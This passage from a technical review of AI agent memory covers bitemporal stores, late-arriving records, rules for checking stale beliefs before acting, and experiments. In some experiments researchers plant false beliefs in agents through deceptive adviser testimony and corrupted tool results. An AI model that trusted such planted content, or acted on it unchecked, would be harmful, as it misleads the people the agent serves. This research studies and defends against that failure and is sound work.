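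The distinction also matters for conclusions the agent has already drawn. If Alice's prescription changes in April, a summary of her treatment in March still holds, but a correction to the March record casts doubt on it. TGMS has a component that sets aside any stored summary whose period overlaps with a corrected interval, but Zhang left it out of the main evaluation.

Zhang tested whether the database could answer questions about corrected facts. Some were about the belief before the correction and others about the current belief. On data from a real communication network, TGMS answered 89.7% correctly. Two methods that saw only the latest state of the data answered none correctly. A method that searched written descriptions of the events answered 15.4% correctly, and all of its correct answers were about current beliefs. The test had only 13 questions, which Zhang ran three times. The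 design also favored TGMS, because none of the other methods had access to earlier beliefs.

### A letter that arrives late

Messages don't always arrive in the order of the events they describe. Suppose the doctor did change Alice's prescription on 10 April and the agent has recorded this correctly. On 20 April a clinic forwards a letter from February, which says that Alice is taking erythromycin, another antibiotic. She stopped taking it on 1 March.

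A simple and common rule for memory systems is that the latest message overrides earlier ones. Under this rule, erythromycin replaces amoxicillin because the letter arrived last. The agent has swapped a true belief about Alice's medication for one that stopped being true seven weeks ago, so it will order the wrong drug at the next refill.

If the dates of the erythromycin course are known, a bitemporal store needs only one new row, valid from 1 February to 1 March and recorded on 20 April, and no other row changes. Alice's current medication is still amoxicillin, and the agent can now answer questions about February. The record as of 19 April still shows that the agent had no information about that month.

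If the letter gives no end date for erythromycin, the store has to infer one or leave it open. It could infer that the course ended by 1 March, when penicillin began, but this is only reasonable if Alice takes one antibiotic at a time. If it leaves the end open, erythromycin overlaps with both later prescriptions, and the store has to resolve a contradiction caused only by the missing date.

An agent that reads more than its own conversations is likely to receive some records late. *Time and Space* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a memory design for personal agents that take in bank statements, photographs and hospital forms, where a record may arrive after the fact it describes has ceased to hold. Records can also arrive early. In one of the paper's examples, a user buys a ticket on 26 January for travel on 28 January. If a message announces a prescription that starts next Monday,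 an agent that always treats the latest message as current will switch drugs too soon.

### How TOKI resolves contradictions

TOKI stores each belief as a subject, a property and a value, such as "Alice, medication, amoxicillin", along with both intervals, a confidence score and its provenance. Wang defines a contradiction as two facts with the same subject and property, different values and overlapping valid intervals. When a new fact contradicts a stored one, TOKI applies one of four rules, all of which Wang takes from existing systems:

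- Last writer wins keeps the fact with the latest recording time, in this case amoxicillin.
- Evidence-weighted merging keeps the fact with the higher confidence score.
- Awaiting confirmation leaves the decision to someone outside the system, such as a clinician.
- A policy rule settles the matter in advance, for example through a hospital's list of approved drugs.

If the stored fact loses, TOKI closes that fact's recording interval and inserts the new fact. If the new fact loses, the stored one stays in place. In both cases, TOKI adds an audit row that preserves the provenance of both facts.

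This procedure never shortens a valid interval, so it suits a correction better than a change. When Alice's prescription changes on 10 April, the open-ended penicillin row overlaps with the new amoxicillin row. TOKI treats the overlap as a contradiction and closes penicillin's recording interval. An ordinary query on 20 April about what Alice took on 20 March returns nothing, because the penicillin row is closed and amoxicillin starts only on 10 April. The agent can still find penicillin by querying the record as of an earlier date. To avoid the gap, whoever enters the change must first end penicillin's valid interval on 10 April so that the rows don't overlap.

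If the late letter gives an end date for erythromycin, the record doesn't overlap with the one for amoxicillin, and TOKI simply stores it. Without an end date, the two records contradict each other, and under "last writer wins" erythromycin replaces amoxicillin. Storing both when a fact held and when the agent learned it doesn't protect the agent if the rule for choosing between facts uses only the recording time.

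Wang mainly addresses what happens when several processes write at once, or when a language model chooses which fact to keep. A model may choose differently if asked again. If it picks a particular fact with probability p, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is one half when p is 0.5. TOKI logs the model's choice before it changes the record, and reads the log if the same question comes up again. In tests with a model that gave varying answers, TOKI had no disagreements in 245 pairs of consecutive trials. Five versions without the log disagreed in 17 to 20% of pairs on average.

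Wang also examined six existing memory systems. Five kept no audit record from which an overwritten fact could be recovered, and Wang did not assess the sixth on this point. Wang compared TOKI with three other systems on 50 questions each and found no clear difference in accuracy.

### How LEDGER merges the two times

*LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) defines valid time and recording time separately, but its system treats them as equal. It gives every value the date of the message that reports it and ignores dates in the text. If a user writes "we migrated last Tuesday", LEDGER dates the migration to the day of the message.

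In LEDGER, a language model extracts facts from conversations, and fixed rules determine which ones the system accepts. Users, tool results and code changes have the highest trust level, documents come next, and the agent's own messages come last. A new value replaces the current one only if its source is at least as trusted. Otherwise LEDGER keeps the new value for auditing and never returns it as an answer.

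Islam and colleagues give the example of a payment service's database. On day 1, a user says that it runs PostgreSQL 14. On day 3, a project document lists version 12, which LEDGER marks as disputed. On day 9, a migration log records version 16, so LEDGER ends version 14's valid interval and starts a new entry. On day 10, LEDGER answers "version 16" to a question about the present and "version 14" to a question about day 6.

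This is correct if the migration took place on day 9. But if the log had shown that the service had run version 16 from the start, LEDGER would still have reported version 14 for day 6, because it treats every replacement as a change. TOKI instead treats every contradiction as a correction. Applied to Alice's record, LEDGER would report penicillin for every date before 15 April. If the March entry was wrong, that whole history is false. If the doctor changed the prescription on 10 April, LEDGER is wrong about the five days before the agent learned of the change.

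The trust levels can protect against the late letter if Alice herself told the agent about amoxicillin, because a document can't override what she said. But this protection depends on the type of source, not the letter's age. If the amoxicillin entry had also come from a document, the February letter would replace it. Islam and colleagues also acknowledge the opposite failure, in which a newer, correct document cannot replace an older statement by the user.

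Despite this simplification, LEDGER did well in its developers' tests. On artificial coding conversations not used during development, a version that can also search past messages answered 91.1% of questions correctly, while a model given the full history answered 83.3%. On 210 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories, both scored 74.8%, but LEDGER needed only 1% of the text. Sessions in these tests arrive in chronological order, so the results provide little evidence of how much the assumption reduces accuracy when news arrives late. There is some evidence that the reduction can be substantial. Wang reports that another system, TSM, gained 12.2 percentage points on LongMemEval and a similar benchmark by separating the date of a conversation from the date of the event it mentions.

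### Auditing a harmful action

Suppose an agent orders penicillin for Alice and the order turns out to be a mistake. An investigator will want to know whether the order was wrong given what the agent had been told, or whether the world changed afterwards. Banu (2026) points out in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* that a memory with only one kind of time can't distinguish a world that changed after the decision from a record that someone corrected later, because in both cases the agent used to believe one thing and now believes another.

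If the store records both when a fact held and when the agent learned it, the investigator can run two queries about d, the day of the decision. The first, answer(k, d, d), returns what the store held on that day. The second, answer(k, d, now), returns the best current account of what was true on that day. The two results correspond to the records r̂ and r* in the test for whether a belief caused a failure.

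| Date of the penicillin order | Record on that day | If the prescription changed on 10 April | If the entry was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 April | penicillin | The order was right when the agent placed it | The agent acted on a false belief |
| 12 April | penicillin | The agent acted on an outdated belief | The agent acted on a false belief |
| 18 April | amoxicillin | The agent's record was right, so the fault lies elsewhere | The agent's record was right, so the fault lies elsewhere |

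The remedies differ too. If the agent's belief was outdated on 12 April, the doctor's office may need to report changes faster, or the agent may need to ask before ordering. If the belief was false, the investigator has reason to check whatever else came from the person or form behind the March entry. If the agent placed the order on 18 April, the investigator should look at how it searches its memory and plans its actions.

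The store shows what was available to the agent, which may differ from what the agent read. On 18 April, the search may have failed to return the amoxicillin row, or an old summary may still have been in the model's context. The agent may also have read about amoxicillin in a conversation hours before the memory system recorded it. An investigator therefore needs a log of what entered the context. If a language model chose between contradictory facts, the log should also include its choice, since running the model again may give a different result.

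Auditing can conflict with privacy. When a user asks LEDGER to forget a fact, it erases past values along with the current one and leaves a marker that something was deleted. Nobody can then use the store to find out what the agent believed when it acted.

### Tests with facts out of order

Few tests check how memory systems handle facts that arrive late, and some reward the wrong behaviour. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) reviews existing benchmarks and notes that in PI-LLM the correct answer is always the last value given, so a system that always trusts the latest message would get full marks. In the benchmarks of *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), the order of arrival is deliberately the only clue to which fact is current. This stops systems from relying on labels such as "deprecated", but it also means the last fact to arrive is always right.

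Toma, de Kernier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Downstream QA*, tested a memory system with some protection against observations that arrive late. Its "temporal guard" stops an observation from replacing a fact that the system has updated since the observation's date. Toma and colleagues inspected the memory store itself after each document, because a capable model can sometimes answer correctly from a faulty memory.

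Such a guard would keep the erythromycin letter from replacing amoxicillin in Alice's record, but it could also block a legitimate correction. Suppose a pharmacy receipt from early March turns up in April and proves that she was given amoxicillin from the start. The receipt should change what the agent believes about March, but a guard that compares only observation dates would reject it because it is older than the last update to her record.

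A system with a guard can still be unreliable in other ways. Across 30 sequences of changing facts, this system identified the right operation, such as creating, reinforcing or replacing a fact, only 20% of the time.

### Where the dates come from

A store can take recording times from its own clock, but it usually has to get valid times from text. Rajah (2026) observes in *post-graph-rag* that most prose doesn't state dates. Rajah's system treats undated relations as always valid and uses document order to decide which relations to replace, so a document that arrives late can still displace a current fact. The system in *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) typically takes the valid time from when the conversation took place. A store can therefore have separate fields for the two times and still put nearly the same date in both. A stated date may also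 be the wrong one, for example if the agent takes the date a form was printed as the start of treatment.

Even incomplete dates can be useful if they are in the model's input. When Rajah included each relation's validity period there, accuracy on LongMemEval's temporal reasoning questions rose from 49.6% to 88.1%.

Cheng and colleagues stress that an open end date means only that a fact is still true as far as the system knows. SQL:2011 doesn't allow a period's start or end to be empty, according to Illuminated Computing's *Survey of SQL:2011 Temporal Features* (2019), so designers often fill in a date in the distant future. TOKI uses 31 December 9999. A program that takes this date literally will treat a prescription with an unknown end as lasting until then.

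Some facts have a natural end date. A course of antibiotics may last only a week or two, so an agent could record when Alice's should finish and ask about it then. But agents can fail to notice when such a date has passed. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) analysed 940 responses from agents resuming a conversation after a break. The agents reliably looked up the date when the prompt left it out, but they still often described past appointments as upcoming.

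Other facts stop being true unpredictably and without any announcement. When the owners of the release branch protected it in April, nobody told the coding agent. In May, a bitemporal store would still list the branch as unprotected, with a valid interval that began in March and has no end date. The entry would remain unchanged until the agent checked the branch's settings or tried to push.

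## The decision to check a belief before acting

The agent's March note about the release branch is less likely to be true six months later, even though its wording hasn't changed. The agent could query the branch's settings before relying on the note, but queries take time and money. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how likely the belief is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do and what else the agent could do.

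### How a belief loses reliability

A Bayesian filter assigns a probability b(x) to each possible state x of the world and alternates between two steps:

- Prediction: b⁻(x′) = Σₓ P(x′ | x) b(x). The agent works out how the world may have moved since the last observation.
- Correction: b(x′) = P(o | x′) b⁻(x′) / Σ_y P(o | y) b⁻(y). The agent makes an observation o and gives more weight to the states in which o was likely.

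The branch has two states, protected and unprotected. Let q be the probability that the note is wrong. Suppose the owners protect unprotected branches at rate λ and lift the protection again at rate μ. The prediction step then has a simple solution, which Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, use to schedule an agent's checks:

q(t + Δ) = q∞ + (q(t) − q∞) e^(−(λ + μ)Δ), where q∞ = λ / (λ + μ)

If owners never lift protection (μ = 0) and the note was right at the start, this reduces to q = 1 − e^(−λt). With λ = 0.05 a month, the chance that the note is wrong after six months is 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 0.26. If owners also lift protection at a rate of 0.02 a month, the chance after six months is about 0.24, and it eventually levels off at 0.71 instead of approaching 1.

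For the correction step, suppose the agent consults a project handbook that matches the real settings nine times in ten. If the handbook lists the branch as unprotected, q falls from 0.26 to (0.26 × 0.1) / (0.26 × 0.1 + 0.74 × 0.9), or about 0.04. If it lists the branch as protected, q rises to about 0.76. The next prediction starts from the new value.

Under a constant rate λ, a fact that has lasted a year is no more likely to change tomorrow than a new one. That assumption doesn't suit a ten-day course of antibiotics. Robotics researchers use a more general method, the persistence filter, to estimate whether an object a robot saw earlier is still there. *Perpetua* (2025) describes it as a model of how long a feature exists before it disappears. As *PreSIST* (2026) explains, the belief decays between observations in proportion to a survival function S(t), the prior probability that the object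 lasts beyond time t. For the antibiotics, S(t) would stay near 1 for nine days and then drop steeply.

### The simplest rule for checking

Suppose a check costs c and is always right, acting on a wrong belief costs L, and an agent that discovers the error can avoid the loss for free. Acting without a check has an expected loss of qL, so the check pays when

(1 − e^(−λt)) L > c

With a 0.26 chance of error and a check that costs 2 units, the check pays if L is above about 7.7.

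This applies the value of information, which *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) defines as the difference between an agent's expected utility before and after receiving the information. Here the value is qL, so the agent should give up at most that much utility to check the belief.

The same rule gives the age at which a belief needs checking, t = −ln(1 − c/L) / λ. Because L depends on how the belief is used, no single expiry date suits every use. If the loss from a mistake is 20 units, the agent should check once the note is 2.1 months old. If the loss is 200 units, it should check after six days, and if the loss is 2 units or less, it should never check.

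### Reversible and irreversible actions

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shipping address that a user supplied sixty days ago. An agent can reasonably use the address unchecked to send routine printed documents, but should confirm it before sending something valuable. The address, its age and its source are the same in both cases, so no score computed from the memory alone can distinguish them.

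An agent has less reason to check a belief before a reversible action, because L is lower. Suppose an agent needs to free up space, and its six-month-old note lists a directory as unused, with the same 0.26 chance of being wrong. If the agent moves the files to an archive and somebody turns out to need them, the loss is the 3 units it takes to restore them. If it deletes them permanently, the loss is 100 units. The expected losses are 0.8 and 26 units, so a check that takes 2 units is worthwhile only before the deletion.

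However, an action is reversible in practice only if someone notices the mistake in time. If there is a 5% chance that nobody notices it before the archive is emptied, L for the move becomes 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 100 = 7.85. That is just above the threshold of 7.7, so the agent should check its belief even before the move.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of taking the loss into account. They kept the action and the memory fixed and changed only the size of the loss, with 500 cases at each of three levels. Their system checked in 0%, 15.8% and 62.8% of cases as the loss rose, while a version that ignored the loss checked in 15.8% of cases at every level. At the highest level, the version that ignored the loss carried out harmful actions in 64.2% of cases, and the full system in none. The two behaved identically at the middle level.

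### When a safe alternative exists

An agent that finds the branch protected can open a pull request, but this costs more than a push because someone has to review it. Let K be the extra cost. A pull request works whether or not the branch is protected, so the agent has three options:

- Push without checking, with an expected loss of qL.
- Open a pull request without checking, at a cost of K.
- Check first, then push if the branch is unprotected and open a pull request if it isn't, at an expected cost of c + qK.

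Checking is the best option when c < min{q(L − K), (1 − q)K}. The first term is what the agent saves by avoiding a wrong push, and the second is what it saves by avoiding an unnecessary pull request.

If a pull request costs only 1 unit more than a push, the second term is 0.74, and a check costing 2 units is never worthwhile, however large the loss L is. The agent should push if L is below 3.9 and otherwise open a pull request. If the pull request costs 10 units more, the check is worthwhile once L exceeds 17.7.

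### Imperfect checks

A check that can be wrong is worth less than a perfect one, and at very high stakes it may be worth nothing. The table compares a perfect check with checking the handbook, which is right 90% of the time. Either check lowers the payoff by 2 units, and a pull request lowers it by 10 units more than a push does.

| Best choice | With a perfect check | With a check that is right 90% of the time |
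|---|---|---|
| Push without checking | L below 17.7 | L below 21.8 |
| Check first | L above 17.7 | L between 21.8 and 190 |
| Open a pull request without checking | never | L above 190 |

The upper limit exists because a 4% chance of error remains even after the handbook confirms the note. If a wrong push does 300 units of harm, that remaining risk outweighs the burden of a pull request, so the agent would open one whatever it found in the handbook and has no reason to read it. Wang and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for any imperfect check of this kind, although the middle range disappears if the check is too burdensome. A designer who makes an agent check more as the stakes rise therefore also has to let it decline without checking.

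They also point out that a check's value comes entirely from the cases in which the answer changes what the agent does. It is a mistake to score a check by how much it is expected to reduce the risk of the planned action, because that expected reduction is always zero. A planner that used this score would never choose to check. For example, consulting the handbook lowers q to 0.04 in 69% of cases and raises it to 0.76 in the other 31%, and these average out to the original 0.26.

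An agent also gets noisy evidence about a belief, without a separate check, whenever it uses the belief and sees whether the result was right. Many memory systems count successes and failures equally. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can make them very slow to detect a change. Suppose a memory gives the right answer 95% of the time while its facts hold, and 75% of the time after some of them change. A failure is then five times as likely as before (25% instead of 5%), while a success is only slightly less likely (75% instead of 95%). On a logarithmic scale, one failure should count about as much as seven successes. With equal weights, the memory's score keeps rising after the change because the memory is still right more often than wrong.

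### Many beliefs and few checks

When an agent can make only a few checks, it should choose those with the most value for the resources they use. Wu and colleagues value a check at min{qℓ, (1 − q)g}, where q is the probability that the belief is outdated, ℓ is the loss from using an outdated belief, and g is the gain the agent misses by not using a true one. With ℓ = 20 and g = 5, a check is worth 0.4 when q is 0.02, 4 when q is 0.2, and 0.5 when q is 0.9. A belief that is almost certainly outdated doesn't need a check, because the agent can stop using it.

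The scheduler multiplies this value by how often the agent uses the belief and how long the answer will stay useful, then divides by the number of actions the check takes. It runs the check only if the result exceeds a minimum, which rises when the budget is tight. In a simulated world where paths closed and prices changed without notice, the scheduler spent 11.0% of the agent's steps on checks when it had no budget limit. A policy that ignored how many actions a check takes spent 70.7%, yet its success rate was 4.5 percentage points lower than the scheduler's with a limited budget.

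Ranking checks one at a time can fail when an action depends on several beliefs. Suppose a push is safe only if two separate notes are both right, and each has a 0.26 chance of error. A wrong push carries a loss of 100 units, a pull request 10 and each check 2. After confirming one note, the agent would still open a pull request, because the other note gives a push an expected loss of 26. The single check therefore has no value. But checking the second note whenever the first is right reduces the total expected loss to about 8, below the 10 for a pull request. In one of Wang and colleagues' development tests, a system that valued checks one at a time carried out only 17% of the safe actions. When it could also look two checks ahead, it carried out all of them, and it took no harmful actions in either case.

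Search engines face a related problem, because they have to keep their copies of web pages current. *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, by Cho and Garcia-Molina, studied this with data from 270 websites. According to *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages* (2020), the best policy may ignore pages that change too often, because a new copy would soon be outdated again. This reasoning applies less to an agent that checks just before it acts, since the answer only has to stay true until the action is complete.

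Language models do not reliably choose the most valuable checks themselves. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026), models that were allowed two checks looked up the source of a decisive constraint in only about one episode in five.

### Unknown rates of change

All these calculations need λ, which an agent rarely knows. Using an average rate for a group of facts can be badly misleading. Suppose half of an agent's notes never change and the other half change at a rate of 0.1 a month, so the average is 0.05. After five years, the average rate implies that 95% of the notes are outdated, but the true share is about 50%.

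Real data show a similar gap. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed 19,099 servers in a public registry of tools for AI agents over 89 days. Compounding the daily rate of change predicted that 73% of entries would change in that time, but only 19% did.

In the registry, rechecking the 5% of entries that had changed most in the past caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed later. The share drops to about 10% when servers new to the registry are included.

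An agent can instead learn the rates by checking. *Learning to Crawl* (2019) analyses a method that spends an initial period estimating how often each web page changes and then commits to a schedule. The total extra loss, compared with a schedule based on the true rates, grows only with the square root of time, so the average extra loss per day shrinks towards zero. This guarantee assumes that the rates stay constant.

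A fixed schedule for checking beliefs can fail when its estimates of how long facts last are wrong. Wu and colleagues tested a schedule based on published estimates. The agent succeeded at 68.3% of the relevant steps when the estimates matched the simulated world, but at only 46.7% when they didn't. Wu and colleagues' own scheduler stayed between 66.5% and 69.7%.

### Beliefs that confirm themselves

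Some false beliefs survive any amount of experience because they lead the agent to avoid the actions that would disprove them. Economists study this as self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines it as a situation in which each player chooses the best strategy given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens as a result. The beliefs may still be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently.

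*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) applies the idea to a single agent with beliefs about causes. It defines a steady state as a belief and an action, where the action is optimal given the belief and what the agent then observes doesn't change the belief. In the paper's example, the fictional Aition tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because its members believe that the sun wouldn't rise otherwise.

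| Action | Prediction if the ritual causes sunrise | What actually happens |
|---|---|---|
| Perform the ritual | The sun rises | The sun rises |
| Skip the ritual | The sun does not rise | The sun rises |

The Aitions could discover the error only by skipping the ritual. They never skip it because they assign a value of 9 to a day with the ritual and 0 to a day without it.

Halpern and colleagues contrast this with a colonial governor in India who pays a bounty for dead cobras. He expects the number of snakes to fall, but people breed them for the money, some escape, and the number rises. He withdraws the bounty because the result doesn't fit his model. Like the Aitions, he acts on a false belief, but his preferred action happens to expose it.

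In a third example, the agent never settles on one action. It can choose left or right, and it believes one succeeds 75% of the time and the other 50%, but both succeed 50% of the time. If it keeps choosing right, it eventually concludes from the results that left is better. It then switches to left, gets the same results, and switches back, and this cycle repeats forever.

The coding agent can fall into the Aitions' trap if it wrongly believes that a branch is protected. It opens pull requests, which always work, so it never learns that it could push directly. If it wrongly believes that the branch is unprotected, it finds out when its first push is rejected. A false belief that an action is forbidden can therefore last longer than a false belief that it is allowed.

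A false belief can do continuing harm when acting on it produces the result the agent expects. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that a server will crash unless it is restarted every night. The agent restarts the server each night, cutting off its users, and every morning the server is running, as the agent expected.

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium and the Lucas Critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) argues that to escape a self-confirming false belief, players must experiment enough with actions they would normally avoid. In the server example, the agent would have to skip a restart. Suppose each restart costs 1 unit, a crash costs 50, and one night without a restart shows whether restarts are necessary. Over a year, the experiment is worthwhile if the agent thinks there is at least a 12% chance that they are unnecessary. If it can run the experiment on a test copy for 3 units, a chance of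 just under 1% is enough, provided that the copy behaves like the real server.

An agent that is completely certain sees no value in either experiment. Halpern and colleagues therefore consider an agent that suspects its beliefs are incomplete without knowing what it is missing. It values an action a at

ξ(a) v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (the value of a according to its current beliefs)

where ξ(a) is its estimate of the chance that a produces something it can't explain, and v* is what it expects such a discovery to be worth. This can make skipping the ritual worthwhile, but the agent has little basis for estimating either number. Halpern and colleagues also note that the prospect of a discovery matters only when the familiar options have low expected payoffs, so an agent that is doing fairly well may never explore.

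Better feedback can sometimes replace a risky experiment. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) proves for a class of games that more informative feedback shrinks the set of self-confirming outcomes. If the agent believes that the server crashes because it runs out of memory, it can measure memory use during the day to see whether it is rising. The coding agent can query the branch's settings to see whether the branch is protected. Suppose there is a 0.26 chance that it is unprotected, in which case the agent would save 1 unit per push. A query that uses 2 units isn't worthwhile for a single delivery, but over twelve deliveries the expected saving is about 3 units, so checking once is worthwhile.

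## Experiments that plant a false belief and count the consequences

Designing a rule for checking beliefs requires estimates of how often a wrong belief leads to harm, and experiments can supply some of them. A researcher gives an agent a false belief, lets it act, and compares the result with runs in which the belief was absent or correct. Peng and colleagues did this by corrupting records in one condition of their StateWise tests, and others have planted false beliefs through testimony, search results, old maps and invented articles. Across these experiments, the share of runs with harm ranged from zero to about three-quarters.

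### One falsehood under three levels of trust

*Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) describes Copperhollow, a simulated mining settlement where five agents have duties such as drawing water and hauling ore. An agent's beliefs can't alter the settlement's official record. The simulation checks every attempted act against the true state of the world, accepts it if it is possible, and otherwise refuses it and gives a reason. In the deception experiment, the agents are deterministic programs, not language models. They act on their beliefs, whatever the source, and cannot learn from a refusal.

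Marsden and colleagues had an outside adviser tell all five agents the same falsehood at the same minute of the game. It was about the production of a batch of material that had never existed, and they worded it so that any agent that believed it would act on it. They ran each trust setting three times, and each run lasted a simulated week.

| Trust in the adviser | What the agents did with the falsehood | Futile attempts in each run | Attempts accepted |
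|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting (+0.6) | All five stored it | 961, 837, 877 | 0 |
| No trust filter | All five stored it | 884, 992, 897 | 0 |
| Distrusting (−0.5) | All five rejected it | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The simulation refused all 5,455 attempts based on the falsehood. (The table lists 5,448 because Marsden and colleagues could not trace seven of them through every step from testimony to refusal.) The trusting agents still believed the falsehood at the end of the week, but it never entered the settlement's record. Harm can therefore be contained without correcting the belief behind it. The agents still wasted much effort, since the same kind of agents completed only 16 to 18 accepted acts in an ordinary week.

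The containment was complete partly because Marsden and colleagues chose a false belief about a batch that didn't exist. The batch couldn't be hauled, so every act based on the belief was impossible. A false belief can also lead an agent to do something possible and harmful, such as a force push with administrator credentials, and a rule that blocks only impossible acts wouldn't prevent that.

The 900 futile attempts reflect the behavior of these agents more than the effect of false beliefs in general. In a separate experiment, Marsden and colleagues replaced the agents with a language model, deepseek-v4-flash, and had them compete for a resource that someone else had reserved. The original agents kept trying and met 39 to 42 refusals per run, while the language model stopped after one to three. Three runs were too few to establish whether it stopped because it had read the refusals or because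 it worked at a different pace. Nobody told the language model the falsehood about the batch, so its reaction to that is unknown.

None of the 5,455 attempts was accepted, but they came from only six runs, in which the agents repeated much the same impossible act against the same fixed rule. If the attempts were independent, the chance of a harmful act getting through would be below about 0.06%, with 95% confidence. Zero failures in six independent runs would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 39% per run. Marsden and colleagues make no such estimate, because they treat the runs as controlled demonstrations and not as a sample. Three runs per setting are enough to show that trust made the difference in this world, where the counts were either zero or above 800, but not how well the rules would work against other falsehoods or a capable agent looking for a way around them.

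Distrusting the adviser seems to have no downside in this experiment because the adviser had nothing true to offer. Marsden and colleagues also let agents consult it about real facts, but it never supplied one in 266 consultations. Another set of Copperhollow experiments better shows how useful beliefs are. In these, a tribunal had to explain why parts of the mine had collapsed, using tool marks and the residents' beliefs. Saboteurs had caused all the collapses counted below.

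| Evidence available to the tribunal | Correct | Unexplained | Innocent cause or person blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear tool marks and beliefs | 70 | 28 | 4 |
| Clear tool marks only | 75 | 27 | 0 |
| Beliefs only | 0 | 42 | 60 |
| Neither | 0 | 102 | 0 |

Without tool marks, the tribunal relied on beliefs and reached 60 false verdicts, but none of the residents had seen the sabotage. When Marsden and colleagues added a truthful eyewitness, the tribunal named the right culprit in 16 more of 107 cases and never named the wrong one. An agent that rejected all testimony would have missed those 16 correct verdicts.

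The history of a belief mattered too. The tribunal didn't look closely for tool marks if the examiner already believed that part of the mine was failing. Marsden and colleagues changed one rule so that each warning also kept the reading it had replaced, which let the tribunal recognise a sudden change and investigate. False verdicts fell from 44 to 4 out of 107, and unexplained cases stayed at 28.

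### A corrupted search result

Language-model agents can change course when later evidence contradicts a belief. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* tested how often they do. The experiment started from runs in which an agent had correctly answered a question from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. It replaced one tool result that the answer depended on with a corrupted version, then let the agent continue with accurate tools. The experiment covered six kinds of corruption and three models, with 3,175 corrupted runs in total.

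The agents still reached the right answer in 87.5% of the judged runs. In 54.8% they did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. The model made the most difference to the recovery rate, which was 94 to 98% for gpt-4.1 and 71 to 78% for Llama-3.3-70B. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but usually missed fluent text that was wrong.

Silent recovery is enough if only the answer matters. But if the agent has also saved the corrupted result to its memory store, a later session will read it without any warning.

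The 87.5% probably overstates how well agents revise their beliefs, because an agent may already know the answer and never rely on the corrupted result, which leaves it no false belief to revise. *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) found that reasoning without tools was enough for a small model, Qwen3-4B, to solve 88.0% of the HotpotQA questions on which tools had helped it.

Agents do much worse when they can get the facts only from the tool. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that combined simulated tools for looking up information with tools for acting, such as booking a flight. At a chosen step, the tool returned either an obvious error or a plausible but wrong result. Some faults were permanent, while others affected only the first call, so calling the tool again would have given the right result.

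| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Tasks completed | With a warning that tools may fail |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 77.0% | 76.3% |
| Obvious error, first call only | 49.0% | 75.5% |
| Wrong result, first call only | 5.8% | 27.8% |
| Wrong result, permanent | 6.0% | 25.3% |

The agent completed about as few tasks when the wrong result was temporary as when it was permanent, which suggests that it rarely called the tool again. When the error was temporary, another call could have corrected its belief, but the agent had no apparent reason to make one. The warning helped, but most tasks still failed.

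*ToolRobustBench* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Of the four kinds of disturbance it tested, corrupted tool output lowered success the most for all six models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate fell from 100% to 56.8%. The corruption may have made some tasks impossible, since every model failed the same 95 tasks in one group of 144. However, a human review indicated that the models had missed usable evidence.

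### A safe square that became a hole

An outdated belief can also override an accurate, current observation. *When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) showed this with FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a grid of ice and dies on stepping into a hole. The agent's memory had one entry for each of the 64 squares, such as "safe to walk". Sun and Zhang then turned some safe squares into holes and some holes into safe squares, always leaving a route to the goal. They gave the agent the old memory and a complete, accurate description of the changed grid.

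Sun and Zhang's filter, OMCD, has the model compare its memory with the current grid before it moves. The model judges the entries in batches of ten, and the filter hides the ones judged outdated from later prompts that ask for a move. If the grid changes during the game, the model repeats the comparison. The table gives the share of games that ended in death when changes to clusters of squares had made about 14% of the memory wrong. Each figure covers 250 games on the same 50 grids.

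| Model | Unfiltered memory | Filtered memory | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.4% | 31.6% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 31.2% | 30.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.6% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12.0% | 10.0% | 8.0% |

The filter made less difference to the models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but unfiltered memory was the most dangerous option for all four models. GPT-4o's fatal games with unfiltered memory lasted 8.5 steps on average, compared with 14.5 for its successful ones, so the agent was walking into holes early.

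The filter removed most of the harm that memory had added, but GPT-4o was still not a good player. Giving the filter the correct label for every entry brought no detectable improvement over using the model's own judgments. When GPT-4o died on a changed square with the filter on, it had usually identified the outdated entries well. It stepped into the hole even though the filter had removed the entry calling it safe, so a better belief could not have prevented those deaths. Checking all 64 entries at once worked much less well than checking them in batches, with a death rate of 66.0%.

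All four models did at least slightly better with no memory than with filtered memory. The agent could see the whole grid, so memory gave it no extra information. An agent that sees only part of its world would lose information it needs if its memory were removed.

The filter also depends on how well the model reads the current observation. When Sun and Zhang showed the grid as a picture, GLM-5.1 marked "safe" entries as outdated 5.0% of the time when the square was safe and 4.5% of the time when it was a deadly hole. Its judgments hardly depended on the picture, yet it explained them fluently and without expressing doubt. In a small test with pictures, filtering did not consistently help.

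### Correcting or erasing the belief

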